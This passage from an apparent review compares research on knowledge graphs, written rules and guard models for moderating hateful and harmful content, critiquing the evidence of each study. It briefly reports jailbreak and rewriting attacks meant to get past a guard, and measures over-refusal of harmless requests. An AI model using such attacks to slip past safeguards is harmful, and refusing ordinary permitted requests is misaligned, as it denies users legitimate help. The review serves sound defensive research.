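*Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most striking favourable result with a language model. Its system, MetaTox, draws on graphs built entirely from toxic posts. The researchers took posts labelled toxic in existing datasets and used a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to generate an explanation of why each was toxic. They then used the model to extract triples, such as "white lives matter, is against, black lives matter", from the post and the explanation, and to filter out those that did not express hate. Three datasets yielded 86,350 triples after merging. Annotators checked 100 triples from each dataset's graph and accepted between 82% and 89%.

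To judge a new post, MetaTox has the language model list the entities in the post, then matches each one to the graph entry with the closest embedding. It finds the shortest path between every pair of matched entries, breaks the paths into triples, and adds the triples most similar to the post to the prompt. The matching step always returns an entry, so if the graph had none for Charlottesville, it might return another city, and the system would depend on the later ranking to remove it.

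On Latent Hatred, MetaTox raised Qwen's accuracy from 66.3% to 73.7% and cut the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged from 48.4% to 12.3%. Showing Qwen the two most similar toxic posts, without a graph, gave an accuracy of only 66.7%. BERT, a much smaller model, reached 78.7% when trained on the same dataset but only 40.4% when trained on a different one. MetaTox still scored 73.4% with a graph built from that other dataset.

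MetaTox reduced false alarms but also made Qwen miss more hateful posts, which the published tables do not show directly. About 38% of the posts in Latent Hatred are hateful. If the test set has the same share, the figures imply that Qwen caught about 90% of hateful posts on its own and only about 51% with MetaTox. Accuracy still rose because most posts are harmless. But MetaTox did more than make Qwen lenient, since the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on the chosen threshold, rose from 64.4 to 70.1.

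Some of that leniency may come from the prompt, which gives Qwen two worked examples and an instruction that a post matching none of the triples "is more possible to be benign". The instruction could reduce false alarms whatever the graph contains. That would also explain why a graph from another dataset did almost as well, a result Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that knowledge about hate transfers.

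Other results suggest that the triples do matter. On a second dataset, HateXplain, Qwen's accuracy fell from 71.0% without a graph to 65.4% when the researchers supplied all the neighbours of the matched entries without ranking them. When Llama 3.1 made the judgments, switching to the other dataset's graph raised false alarms on HateXplain from 38.7% to 67.1%. Zhao and colleagues did not test the triples' effect directly, which would mean keeping MetaTox's prompt but removing the triples or replacing them with triples retrieved for a different post.

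### What happens when the facts are wrong

In *Tox-BART*, Yadav, Masud and colleagues (2024) did vary which graph facts the model received, though its task was to explain hateful posts, not detect them. They trained BART, a small language model, to write a short statement of the stereotype behind an implicitly hateful post, and they attached twenty graph facts to each post. One version used the facts that the retrieval method ranked most relevant, while the others used the least relevant facts or a random selection. The facts came from either ConceptNet or StereoKG, a graph of about 4,000 entries on stereotypes from Twitter and Reddit.

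The researchers compared BART's statements with human-written ones, using measures such as BLEU, which scores overlap in wording from 0 to 100. On Latent Hatred, BART scored 38.4 without facts, 47.2 with the most relevant ConceptNet facts, 47.4 with the least relevant and 48.3 with random ones. With StereoKG, the scores were 46.4 for the most relevant facts, 46.9 for the least relevant and 47.3 for random ones. In statistical tests, adding facts of any kind made a significant difference on this dataset, but choosing the relevant ones did not.

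On a second dataset, SBIC, adding facts lowered BART's BLEU score. BART scored 72.2 alone, 68.4 with the most relevant ConceptNet facts, 69.0 with the least relevant and 69.7 with random ones. Relevance helped in only one of the four combinations of graph and dataset, StereoKG with SBIC. There, BART scored 63.6 with the most relevant facts and 60.3 and 60.8 with the other two sets, all below its 72.2 without facts.

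The gain of almost nine points on Latent Hatred seems to have come from having extra text of some kind in the input, and nobody has explained why that helps. Without the swaps, the gain would have looked like evidence that BART used the knowledge. Oddly, BART's BLEU score on SBIC also rose, from 64.9 to 74.6, when the researchers gave it toxicity labels in place of facts and deliberately inverted the "severely toxic" label.

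The retrieval method found little relevant knowledge, so the experiment does not show that such knowledge is useless. Two annotators rated the top-ranked facts for 20 posts from each dataset on a five-point scale. For Latent Hatred, the ConceptNet facts' relevance to the stereotype averaged 0.3 for one annotator and 0.2 for the other. Retrieval has little to match when a post never names its target. The annotators rated the StereoKG facts higher, at 2.35 and 1.15, but those facts still did no better than random ones.

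BART is also far weaker than current models, and a newer test on a related task suggests the opposite. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) examines models that detect moral and social values in political texts, with and without passages from a collection of writing about values. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of extra text, it compares relevant passages with random ones matched in number and total length. The random passages did not reliably help either of the two models tested, including Gemma-3-12B, but passages chosen for the sentence did. The gains were modest, and the knowledge came from texts rather than a graph.

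Researchers outside content safety have designed finer controls that would suit a system like MetaTox. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), which studies answers based on an ontology, compares the correct background with background retrieved for another question and with random passages of equal length from the same source. It also hides the names of key concepts to see whether the model depends on them. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) keeps a graph's entities but shuffles the relations between them. If a hate-speech model did equally well with shuffled relations, it would be using the graph only as a list of words.

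### TIDIER

The clearest evidence that a graph's structure can matter comes from a system that applies ordinary rules to the graph. *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for image generators that looks for hateful prompts and rewrites them. Its graph has 49 concepts, mostly groups that hateful content targets, each with a neutral term. The graph also contains slurs and coded words, types of object, and 31 patterns that combine a group, an action and an object into a known stereotype.

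TIDIER first replaces any slur on its list with the neutral term. It then parses the prompt and looks for the stereotype patterns. In "a Muslim man near explosives at an airport", it finds a religious identity near a weapon, a combination that the graph links to a terrorist stereotype. It rewrites the prompt as "a Muslim person walking through an airport". Neither "Muslim" nor "airport" triggers the rule alone. If no slur or pattern matches, TIDIER compares the prompt's embedding with the concepts' embeddings. A second stage checks the image shortly before it is finished and can send the generator back to an earlier step.

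The researchers tested TIDIER on 1,000 prompts: 400 with explicit hate, 400 with implicit hate and 200 harmless ones that mention identity groups. The slur list alone had an F1 of 0.41 on implicit hate, and adding the patterns raised this to 0.79. The full system cut the average toxicity score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images from 0.28 to 0.10, according to an independent classifier. Gemma-4-E2B, a small language model asked to rewrite the prompts, made them less toxic than TIDIER did, but it altered 82% of the harmless ones, compared with 12% for TIDIER. The researchers did not compare TIDIER with a large current model.

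One experiment replaced the graph with a scrambled version that kept the same entries, the same kinds of link and the same number of links per entry, but connected the entries at random. F1 on implicit hate fell from 0.81 to 0.50, and the share of harmless prompts that the system altered rose from 12% to 27%. A version with the same slurs and concept embeddings but no links reached an F1 of 0.61, so randomizing the links lowered F1 more than removing them.

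This result is strong evidence that the graph matters in TIDIER, but weak evidence about systems like MetaTox. TIDIER's rules follow the graph's links mechanically, so scrambling the links was bound to stop the rules from working. A language model that receives the same links as text may not use them. TIDIER's mechanical use of the graph helps auditors because it logs the slur or pattern it matched and the replacement it made, and changing that entry in the graph changes the result.

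| Study | What uses the added knowledge | Result with wrong or random knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Lin | Small classifier | Not tested |
| Brook and Markov | Small classifier | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Language model, through its prompt | Not tested |
| Yadav and colleagues | BART, writing explanations | As good as relevant facts in three of four combinations |
| *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* | Two language models, detecting values | No reliable gain |
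| Kaippilly Mana and colleagues | Matching rules | F1 on implicit hate falls from 0.81 to 0.50 |

The patterns also covered some combinations that nobody had listed. When the researchers removed certain stereotypes from the graph but kept the broader classes of group, action and object, TIDIER still scored 0.76 on prompts with the missing combinations, compared with 0.54 for the version without links. However, removing half of the slurs and patterns cut F1 on implicit hate to 0.58. To find concepts missing from the graph, TIDIER relies on an outside learned classifier. It collects prompts and images that the classifier labels harmful but that resemble nothing in the graph, and people review the proposed additions. In a test with deliberately deleted concepts, this process flagged 79% of the relevant prompts and 3% of harmless ones.

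### Symbols and film scenes

A knowledge graph can be well built without anyone knowing whether it improves moderation. *OnToxKG* (Martinez Pandiani, Tjong Kim Sang and Ceolin, 2026) presents an ontology called OnToX and a knowledge graph, OnToxKG, that uses it to describe 799 potentially toxic symbols. The symbols come from an advocacy group's database of extremist signs, slogans and images. The graph holds 110,657 triples and links each symbol to its ideology, the places where people use it, and entries in Wikidata and the dictionary database WordNet.

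The researchers used a reasoner and other automated checks to confirm that the graph was consistent, but they did not test it as a classifier. They ran example queries on four memes, three hateful and one harmless, after ChatGPT had described the images. One meme played on "4/20", which is both Hitler's birthday and slang for smoking cannabis. It shared more concepts with Nazi symbols than with cannabis. This result is promising, but four memes are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers acknowledge that the graph could lead to false positives. Each symbol is linked to about 42 WordNet concepts on average, so a harmless meme could easily share some.

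In *SenBen*, Akyon and Temizel (2026) have the model output the graph. Their dataset describes 13,999 frames from 157 films as graphs of people and objects, with attributes such as "bloody" or "distress" and relations such as "holding" or "hitting". A frame might show a bent-over man snorting powder. Each frame also has tags from a list of 16, such as violence or illegal drugs. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the descriptions, and one of the researchers corrected them.

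Akyon and Temizel argue that such a graph serves as the explanation and that platforms could apply different policies to it without retraining the model. They trained a small model to produce both graphs and tags. It reached an F1 of 0.85 at deciding whether a frame was sensitive, compared with 0.66 for OpenAI's moderation service, but only the small model was trained on film frames like those in the test.

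However, a separate part of the model predicts the tags directly from the image, not from the graph, because this worked better than having the part that writes the graph predict them too (F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.52). The model could therefore tag a frame as violent while its graph shows nobody hitting anyone, and correcting the graph would not change the tag. A platform could instead write rules that derive the tags from the graph, but the small model found only about 24% of the relations in the test frames, so rules that depend on who is doing what to whom would miss most cases. Gemini 3 Pro found 73%, but it had the advantage of having drafted the reference descriptions.

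## Experiments that put written rules above learned judgements

Akyon and Temizel's model tags a film frame without using the graph that is meant to explain the tag. Other systems apply written rules last, to turn the learned models' scores or answers into a verdict. These systems differ in how much of the policy they leave to the models.

### Weighted rules over category scores

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025), first released in July 2024, describes an early system of this kind. Guard models such as Llama Guard learn to recognise each category of harm from examples, without explicit rules for how the categories relate. R2-Guard adds 52 written rules. Of these, 35 link a category to the verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", and 17 link categories to each other, such as "weapon use implies violence".

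Each rule has a weight, and a message can break a rule at a cost that depends on the weight. R2-Guard works this out with a Markov logic network, which goes through every combination of true and false for statements such as "this is self-harm" and "this is unsafe". Each combination μ receives a value:

F(μ | x) = ∏ᵢ [pᵢ(x)μᵢ + (1 − pᵢ(x))(1 − μᵢ)] × exp(Σⱼ wⱼ I[μ satisfies rule j])

Here x is the message, and μᵢ is 1 if the combination makes statement i true and 0 if it makes it false. The learned models supply pᵢ(x), their score for statement i. The weight of rule j is wⱼ, and I equals 1 if the combination satisfies the rule and 0 if it breaks it. The first factor is the probability of the combination if the learned scores were independent, and the second increases it for every rule that the combination satisfies. The final score is the share of the total value that belongs to combinations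 in which "unsafe" is true:

P(unsafe | x) = (sum of F where "unsafe" is true) / (sum of F over all combinations)

Suppose the learned models score a message at 0.8 for self-harm and 0.4 for unsafe, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe", with a weight of 2. Of the four possible combinations of labels, only the one where "self-harm" is true and "unsafe" is false breaks the rule. The rule multiplies the learned probability of each of the other three by e², or about 7.39.

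| Self-harm | Unsafe | Learned probability | Keeps the rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | Yes | 2.36 |
| True | False | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
| False | True | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Yes | 0.59 |
| False | False | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |

The two unsafe combinations account for 2.95 of the total 4.32, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.4 to 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule changes the decision from pass to block.

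The calculation also lowers the probability of self-harm from 0.8 to 0.66, because the low score for "unsafe" counts against it. Even an infinitely large weight on the rule would raise "unsafe" only to 0.77. Someone who saw the rule and a self-harm score of 0.8 would probably expect "unsafe" to score at least 0.8, so reading the rule is not enough to predict the score. If the learned model had scored self-harm at 0.3, the same rule would have given "unsafe" a score of 0.47 and let the message through.

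Kang and Li give the example of a message about a woman who wants to hurt herself after a drunken sexual encounter. No category score reaches 0.5, and the learned score for "unsafe" is 0.48, but the rules raise it to 0.63.

R2-Guard learns its rule weights either from labelled messages or from randomly generated scores that count as unsafe whenever any category exceeds 0.5. On two test sets, both methods worked better than giving every rule a weight of 1. The number of combinations doubles with every added category, so a faster version groups related categories and calculates one group at a time. It took 6% of the full version's reasoning time and scored equally well on average.

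Written rules let outsiders find assumptions that they would not find in a classifier's weights. For example, one of R2-Guard's rules is that a message expressing self-harm intent does not contain self-harm instructions. A message could easily contain both, and a suicide-prevention charity might well object to the rule.

### How much of the gain came from the rules

R2-Guard's area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.882 on six test sets, compared with 0.772 for Llama Guard. But R2-Guard combines five learned models, including Llama Guard, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules.

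Another comparison separates the effect of the rules from the effect of using more models. When Kang and Li kept the five models, removed the rules and took the highest category score, the average was 0.833. Adding only the rules that link categories to the verdict raised it to 0.841, and adding the rules between categories raised it to 0.882. So of the 0.110 advantage over Llama Guard, 0.061 came from using more models and 0.049 from the rules. The rules added about as much in the first version, which Kang and Li (2024) built on three models, raising the average from 0.816 to 0.869. In a test with seven combinations of three models, the gain ranged from 0.010 to 0.071.

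Nearly half of the 0.049 gain comes from one test set, TwinSafety, where the rules raised the score from 0.642 to 0.780. On the other five, they added between 0.018 and 0.064. Kang and Li wrote TwinSafety themselves, using similar sentences with different implications, such as a question about the chemical formula of cocaine and a question about where to find some. Llama Guard alone scored 0.737 on it, well above the 0.642 for the five models combined without rules. Taking the highest score is evidently a poor way to combine models, because one oversensitive model can set the combined score. A linear classifier trained on the same scores would have been a stronger baseline.

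The results on jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past a guard, look more impressive but are harder to interpret because the test contained no harmless prompts. Across six attacks, R2-Guard detected about 99% of harmful prompts, compared with 75% for the same models without rules, but a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Rules that raise scores, as in both examples above the threshold, would improve the detection rate even if they also caused many false alarms.

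Two more attacks used a language model to rewrite the prompts. R2-Guard's detection rate fell to 58% and 37%, compared with 56% and 28% without the rules. Kang and Li point out that some rewritten prompts were no longer harmful, as when "grab the gun" became "grab the water gun". When a prompt was still harmful, the rules could do little if none of the models had detected the harm.

Kang and Li also tested how easily R2-Guard adapts to new categories. They added hate, sexual content, harassment and violence one at a time, each with its own rules, and R2-Guard scored well on each without retraining the rule weights. But each category also needed a learned model to supply its score. The bank in the earlier example could write "refund scam implies payment fraud" in a minute, but it would still have to find or train a model that recognises refund scams.

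### PL-Guard and its predicates

PL-Guard, from August 2026, uses a general language model to answer every predicate, so a new one needs only a sentence of description. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, set out the process as follows:

1. Someone translates the policy into predicates and rules, once, before the system runs. The rules are in ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities.
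2. The assistant drafts a response to the user's request.
3. A language model reads the request, the draft and one predicate, and has to answer True or False. PL-Guard uses the probability of True as a share of the two, much as ShieldGemma does with Yes and No.
4. ProbLog calculates the probability of each rule. Some rules describe harmful answers and others describe needless refusals.
5. If any rule about harmful answers exceeds 0.5, PL-Guard recommends a refusal or a rewrite. Otherwise, if any rule about needless refusals exceeds 0.5, it recommends a helpful answer. If neither happens, it recommends keeping the draft.
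6. The assistant writes the final response with the rule probabilities and the recommendation in its prompt.

PL-Guard acts on the strongest single rule because the small probabilities of the many rules in a long policy could add up to a false alarm. The assistant doesn't have to follow the recommendation, and Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant may ignore it or follow only part of it.

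The PL-Guard experiment used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that can sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, wrote all the responses and evaluated PL-Guard's predicates. In a rival system, the same model judged each draft against the policy in one step and then revised the draft. A separate model, Qwen3.5, graded the final responses.

| System | Harmful answers, out of 200 | Harmless requests refused, out of 250 |
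|---|---|---|
| No guard | 44 | 5 |
| Policy in the prompt | 0 | 83 |
| Language-model judge | 12 | 13 |
| PL-Guard | 1 | 36 |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers than the judge but also refused 23 more harmless requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on the requests, so the answer would probably differ between a medical helpline and a children's game.

The experiment tests each system at only one setting, so it doesn't show that rules are better than a judge at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A judge with stricter instructions might also have answered fewer harmful requests while refusing more harmless ones. A fairer comparison would adjust both systems until they refused the same number of harmless requests, then count the harmful answers each gave. Their speeds were similar, at about 30 seconds per request for PL-Guard and about 33 for the judge.

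Chatterji and colleagues also wrote the policy at four levels of detail, with help from GPT-5.5.

| Predicates | Harmful answers, out of 200 | Harmless requests refused, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 41 |
| 8 | 3 | 40 |
| 16 | 1 | 36 |
| 24 | 1 | 36 |

The gains stop at 16 predicates, but they amount to three harmful answers and five refusals, too few to show which level is best. In the first row, four predicates and two rules were enough to cut harmful answers from 44 to 4. One of those predicates is whether the request asks for "harmful, illegal, abusive, or dangerous instructions", which is nearly the whole policy. The rule that uses it is easy to read, but the model has made most of the decision before the rule applies.

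### Two traces worked by hand

Chatterji and colleagues publish the scores behind two decisions, both made using four broad predicates. In the first, a user asks how to blow up a balloon and the draft response is a refusal. The model assigns a probability of 0.867 that the draft is a refusal and 0.621 that the request is harmless despite its wording. The rule for needless refusals requires both, and ProbLog treats them as independent, so it multiplies the probabilities to get 0.54. Because this is above 0.5, PL-Guard rightly recommends answering.

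If the model had scored the second predicate only slightly lower, at 0.57 instead of 0.621, the product would have been 0.49 and PL-Guard would have recommended keeping the refusal. The published trace does not include a reason for the 0.621 score.

Multiplication also makes a rule more lenient as conditions are added. If the model is 70% confident in each of two conditions, the rule scores only 0.49 and doesn't fire. With three conditions, the model would need to be about 79% confident in each. A policy writer who adds a condition to make a clause more exact therefore also raises the confidence needed for each condition. Chatterji and colleagues note that the scores are uncalibrated, so predicates with a score of 0.7 may not be true 70% of the time.

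The second trace is a failure, at least by XSTest's labels. A user asks how to get another person's official record, and the draft directs the user to the appropriate government office. The model scores the request at 0.060 for harmfulness and the draft at 0.107. The product of the two scores is 0.006, so PL-Guard recommends keeping the draft, which is a harmful answer according to XSTest's label and the grading model.

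ProbLog drew the correct conclusion from its input scores here, but those scores did not account for the other person's privacy. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding predicates for records about third parties and for whether the user has permission. They also note that sending someone to an official channel is arguably safe, in which case the label is wrong.

A trace is therefore only as good as its predicates. With this one, the builders can rule out the logic and examine the questions and the model instead. But the trace does not explain the 0.060, which an auditor would find as hard to explain as the output of any other learned classifier.

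### SCOPE compiles a policy into code

PL-Guard's rules join predicates with "and" and "or", but real policies can also require counting, or applying one clause only after another. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, October 2026) instead turns a policy into a Python program. The program contains predicates, which a cheap language model answers with a label and no reasoning, and extractors, which are ordinary functions that count words or pick out the last reply in a conversation. The remaining code selects the text for each predicate and turns the answers into a verdict.

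One of their policies concerns customer service. An agent should connect a customer with a person if the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times, and not before. The check has to decide whether the agent acted correctly. In outline, one program from the search does this:

```
needed = ask("Same problem raised three times?", conversation)
done   = ask("Connects the customer to a person?", last_reply)
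return needed == done
```

Anyone can follow this code. However, the difficult part, deciding which turns raise the same problem and counting them, is inside the first question.

SCOPE finds such programs by trial and error. It starts with a single predicate that contains the whole policy, along with a few dozen human-labelled examples, or about a hundred for the largest task. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 traces each of the program's mistakes to a predicate or a line of code and revises the program. The same model then writes new examples on which the program and the policy seem to disagree. Another copy of the model labels each new example without seeing the intended answer, and SCOPE keeps the example only if the label matches that answer. After at most eight rounds, SCOPE selects the program that did best on the original human-labelled examples.

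Two of the invented examples show what the loop can catch. The first exposed a mistake in the code. The task was to audit an automated critic of short fitness messages, each of which must be a single sentence. The critic correctly rejected a two-sentence message, but wrongly said it contained three statements joined by semicolons. The program confirmed that the message broke the rule but didn't check the critic's reason, so it accepted the critic's judgement.

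The second exposed a predicate that no longer matched its clause. A customer complained that a blender had not arrived, then reported that the tracking page showed a signed delivery, and asked for the refund again. Under the policy, a turn doesn't count as a repetition if it adds information that "changes the situation". The predicate had narrowed this to information that changes what the customer fundamentally needs, so it counted three complaints instead of two, and the program incorrectly marked the agent as wrong for not passing the customer on.

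This is a good way to find errors, and it would also be useful for policies that people write by hand. But the same model, Opus, revises the program, invents the examples and labels them. If Opus consistently misreads a clause, both labels will agree and the misreading will enter the program. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on how the labelling model reads the policy.

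They tested SCOPE on four tasks: the critic audit, the customer-service policy, checking whether a research agent's plan uses only the tools available to it, and identifying which tiles on a financial dashboard a user means. The table compares SCOPE with the better of two methods that improve the prompt but leave the policy in one piece. The figures are accuracy for the first three tasks and average overlap with the correct tiles for the last.

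| Task | GPT-5.4 nano, plain prompt | Nano, improved prompt | Nano, SCOPE | Gemini 3.5 Flash, improved prompt | Flash, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic audit | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Customer service | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Research plan | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Dashboard tiles | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With the weaker model, SCOPE averaged 0.83 across the four tasks, compared with 0.63 for improved prompts. Most of this advantage remained when SCOPE ran without the invented examples, which the rival methods never received; its average fell only to 0.79. Another rival, AFlow, also searches for programs that call a model several times, but does not have to follow the structure of the policy. With the weaker model, it scored higher than SCOPE on the customer-service task, 0.86 to 0.82, and lower on the other three.

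With the stronger model, the advantage disappeared on two tasks and shrank on the others. On the critic audit, the search ended with a single predicate that contained the whole policy, because splitting it no longer helped. A company that chooses the most accurate program could therefore end up with nothing to audit. As models improve, the case for explicit rules may depend less on accuracy and more on cost and auditability.

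Mazza and Levi estimate that running their programs on a cheap model costs 9 to 47 times less than giving the whole task to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They also report much steadier verdicts with SCOPE. When they ran the dashboard task five times with SCOPE's program on two open models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3-235B, between 5% and 7% of samples changed verdict at least once. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the whole task at once, 37% and 26% of samples changed, respectively.

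This result can't be credited to the program alone. The systems used different models, and only GPT-5.5 and Gemini reasoned before answering, which can make answers vary. DeepSeek also did the undivided task without reasoning, scoring 0.55 against the program's 0.89, but Mazza and Levi give no stability figure for that run. That figure would have shown whether the stability came from the program or from turning off reasoning. The test also covers only one of the four tasks and only exact repetition, so it doesn't measure brittleness.

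Both researchers work at Plurai, a company in this business, and they designed or adapted all four tasks. None of the tasks is about hate speech or dangerous instructions, though the fitness policy comes closest because it bans judgemental language and unsafe exercise. SCOPE is the best evidence so far that a readable program can be accurate and cheap to run, but its tasks are more about office rules than about harm.

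### Laws that a language model wrote

The three systems described so far enforce policies that a platform or a researcher chose, whereas a 2025 prototype tries to enforce national laws. In *Scalable, Context-Aware NLP Moderation for Child Safety*, Fillies, Mitsikas and colleagues connected the prototype to a Discord chat room, where each new user states a name, age and country.

When a message arrives from a country or state that is new to the system, a small OpenAI model lists the relevant laws. GPT-4o then converts them into facts in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each fact connects a label, such as sexual harassment, or a combination of two labels to a place and a law. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, assigns each message labels from a fixed taxonomy, and a rule engine looks for matching facts. If it finds one, the system deletes the message and posts the law that the user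 supposedly broke.

This seems ideal for auditing, since every deletion comes with a legal citation. The generated facts were all valid Prolog, but that does not guarantee that they state the law correctly. The five sample facts that Fillies and colleagues print only partly match the statutes.

| Label | Law in the generated fact | What the law covers |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit content involving a minor | 18 U.S.C. §2252A | Child sexual abuse material |
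| Sexual harassment | 18 U.S.C. §2244A | Apparently no such section exists; §2244 covers abusive sexual contact |
| Non-consensual sexual content | 18 U.S.C. §2241 | Sexual acts by force or threat, mainly on federal territory or in prisons |
| Dangerous conspiracy, with speech likely to inspire terrorism | 18 U.S.C. §371 | Agreements between people to commit a federal crime or defraud the government |
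| Extremist symbol, with a symbolic threat | California Penal Code §11411 | Displaying such symbols on property or in certain public places to terrorise people |

Only the first clearly fits a chat message. The fourth seems to rest on a coincidence of wording. The taxonomy lists "dangerous conspiracy" next to panic-inducing claims, so it probably means conspiracy theories, whereas the statute concerns criminal conspiracies. Five samples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a precise citation doesn't prove anyone consulted the law.

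The prototype's test results support the same conclusion. Fillies and colleagues tested it on 158 posts that earlier researchers had labelled under an EU decision on hate speech, plus 134 harmless messages from teenagers' chats. Of the 158 posts, 24 were punishable and 134 were highly toxic but lawful. The system found all 24 punishable posts, but only 14.3% of the messages it called illegal were punishable.

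The other published figures imply that the system called 168 messages illegal: the 24 punishable posts, all 134 toxic but lawful ones, and 10 of the harmless ones. So it separated toxic from harmless messages fairly well but did not separate unlawful toxic messages from lawful ones, which was the purpose of the legal rules. In a live chat room, it would have deleted all 168 messages and, for 144 of them, cited a law that the user had not broken.

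Fillies and colleagues say they intended the system to be cautious because it protects children. They suggest that language models learn to treat lawful but toxic speech as forbidden. The error could equally lie in the facts. EU law punishes public incitement to violence or hatred against certain groups, and a fact that makes every post labelled "ethnicity" illegal would omit the incitement requirement. The published results don't show which explanation is right, but the system's records could. If the labels on the 134 posts were accurate, the error is in the facts, and a lawyer could correct them line by line. Fillies and colleagues call for such legal validation. The system already sends new facts to the chat room's administrator, who may not be a lawyer.

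### The five tests with opaque predicates

Readable rules do best on the test of coverage, as PL-Guard's published policies show. The versions with 8 and 24 predicates each have one that covers requests for help with self-harm. The version with 16 doesn't, although its predicates on physical injury and medical harm might catch some of these requests. It also has a predicate for whether the response offers a safe alternative, but no rule uses it. A reader can find both faults in a few minutes without running a model, and neither is apparent from the XSTest scores. But the list of predicates doesn't show what the model counts as "medical harm", so a reader can find missing predicates but can't tell how the model will apply the existing ones.

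A decision can be traced back to a predicate but no further. In R2-Guard and SCOPE, the rules help calculate the verdict, while in PL-Guard they determine only the recommendation. In the child-safety prototype, an outsider can trace a deletion to a Prolog fact, but that fact may have no real connection to the law.

Repeating a decision requires the same model as well as the same rules. Mazza and Levi took programs built for GPT-5.4 nano and ran them unchanged on five open models. Scores on the dashboard task ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, and accuracy on the research plans from 0.69 to 0.86. A regulator who received the program but not the model could not reproduce the verdicts. Retraining a model can also change individual answers even when its overall accuracy stays the same.

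The effects of editing a SCOPE program are predictable only if the edit doesn't change the predicates or their inputs. Rewording a predicate requires new answers from the model, and as the blender complaint shows, a lot can depend on a few words. Edits to R2-Guard can have unpredictable effects even when the predicates stay the same, because its weights were fitted together and removing one rule may leave the others with the wrong weights.

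Users can contest a decision most easily when the predicates are narrow. A user can dispute the claim that she asked for quantities or a way to avoid detection, but "request is harmful: 0.94" gives her little more to dispute than a similarity score would. The prototype's citations are wrong, but a user can at least check them. If it deleted her message under section 2244A, she could look for the section and find that it doesn't exist.

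## Tests of guard models on new categories and changed policies

One of PL-Guard's policies has no predicate for self-harm, but the model behind it may still catch such requests because of what it learned in training. Researchers can measure how much this knowledge helps by withholding a category from a guard model and then testing the model on it. They can also change a rule and check whether the model's verdicts change to match.

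### How a taxonomy gets into a guard model

A guard model can get its taxonomy from its training labels, from its prompt or from both. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from Alibaba whose prompt lists 28 built-in categories by name only, such as "Medicine" and "Economic Crimes". The model learned what these names cover during training. Operators who want to add a category, or change the boundary of an existing one, add a written rule to the prompt. Alibaba publishes a one-line description of each built-in category, but the model doesn't receive these descriptions, so editing them would not affect its classifications.

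A guard model can also learn from its training labels to ignore a harm. If no category covers copyright, annotators who follow the taxonomy will mark a request to reproduce a whole novel as safe, and the model will learn to let such requests through. The model then has the same gap as the written taxonomy, but nobody can find it by reading the weights.

### A guard trained without copyright violations

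*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) tested a guard model called LEG on topics missing from its training data. LEG labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and highlights the words that supposedly justify the label. The version tested has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3.

The training data came from WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. The dataset sorts unsafe prompts by topic. Islam and Surdeanu picked four topics at random and retrained LEG without any examples of them. They then compared its F1 on those topics with that of a version trained on all the training data.

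| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without these four |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 0.873 | 0.622 |
| False or misleading information | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 0.899 | 0.889 |
| Violence and physical harm | 0.987 | 1.000 |

The share of copyright violations that LEG caught fell more steeply than its F1 score. If all the test prompts on a topic are unsafe, there can be no false alarms, so an F1 of 0.622 means that LEG caught about 45% of the violations, down from 77%. Those shares fit 14 and 24 prompts out of 31, respectively, so the sample is small.

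Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising the vocabulary of each topic. The three good results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the training data still contained similar topics, such as a separate one for misinformation that causes material harm. No similar topic remained for copyright, and a request for the full text of a novel reads much like any other request. Even the fully trained LEG did worse on copyright than on any other topic at finding the words that made a prompt unsafe. A guard probably detects a new kind of harm when it resembles one in its training data.

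The experiment is also a milder test than a real gap in a taxonomy would be, because Islam and Surdeanu removed the copyright examples from the training data. Annotators working from a taxonomy without a copyright category would have left those examples in and labeled them safe.

### Noticing that no category fits

LEG could output only "safe" or "unsafe". Identifying unsafe content that no existing category covers is a different task. If the bank's guard labels the request about fake QR codes as phishing, it blocks the request, but the policy's editors see only one more phishing case in the log. If it labels the request as an unlisted harm, the editors learn that they need a new category.

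Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, trained a guard model for text and images to detect when content fits none of the categories in its prompt and to propose a name for the missing category. The prompt contains a taxonomy with 11 broad categories and 28 narrow ones. During training, the researchers shuffled the category numbers so that the model had to rely on the descriptions, and they randomly removed some categories. When the right category was missing, the model earned a reward for reporting this and a further reward for proposing a name close in meaning to the removed category.

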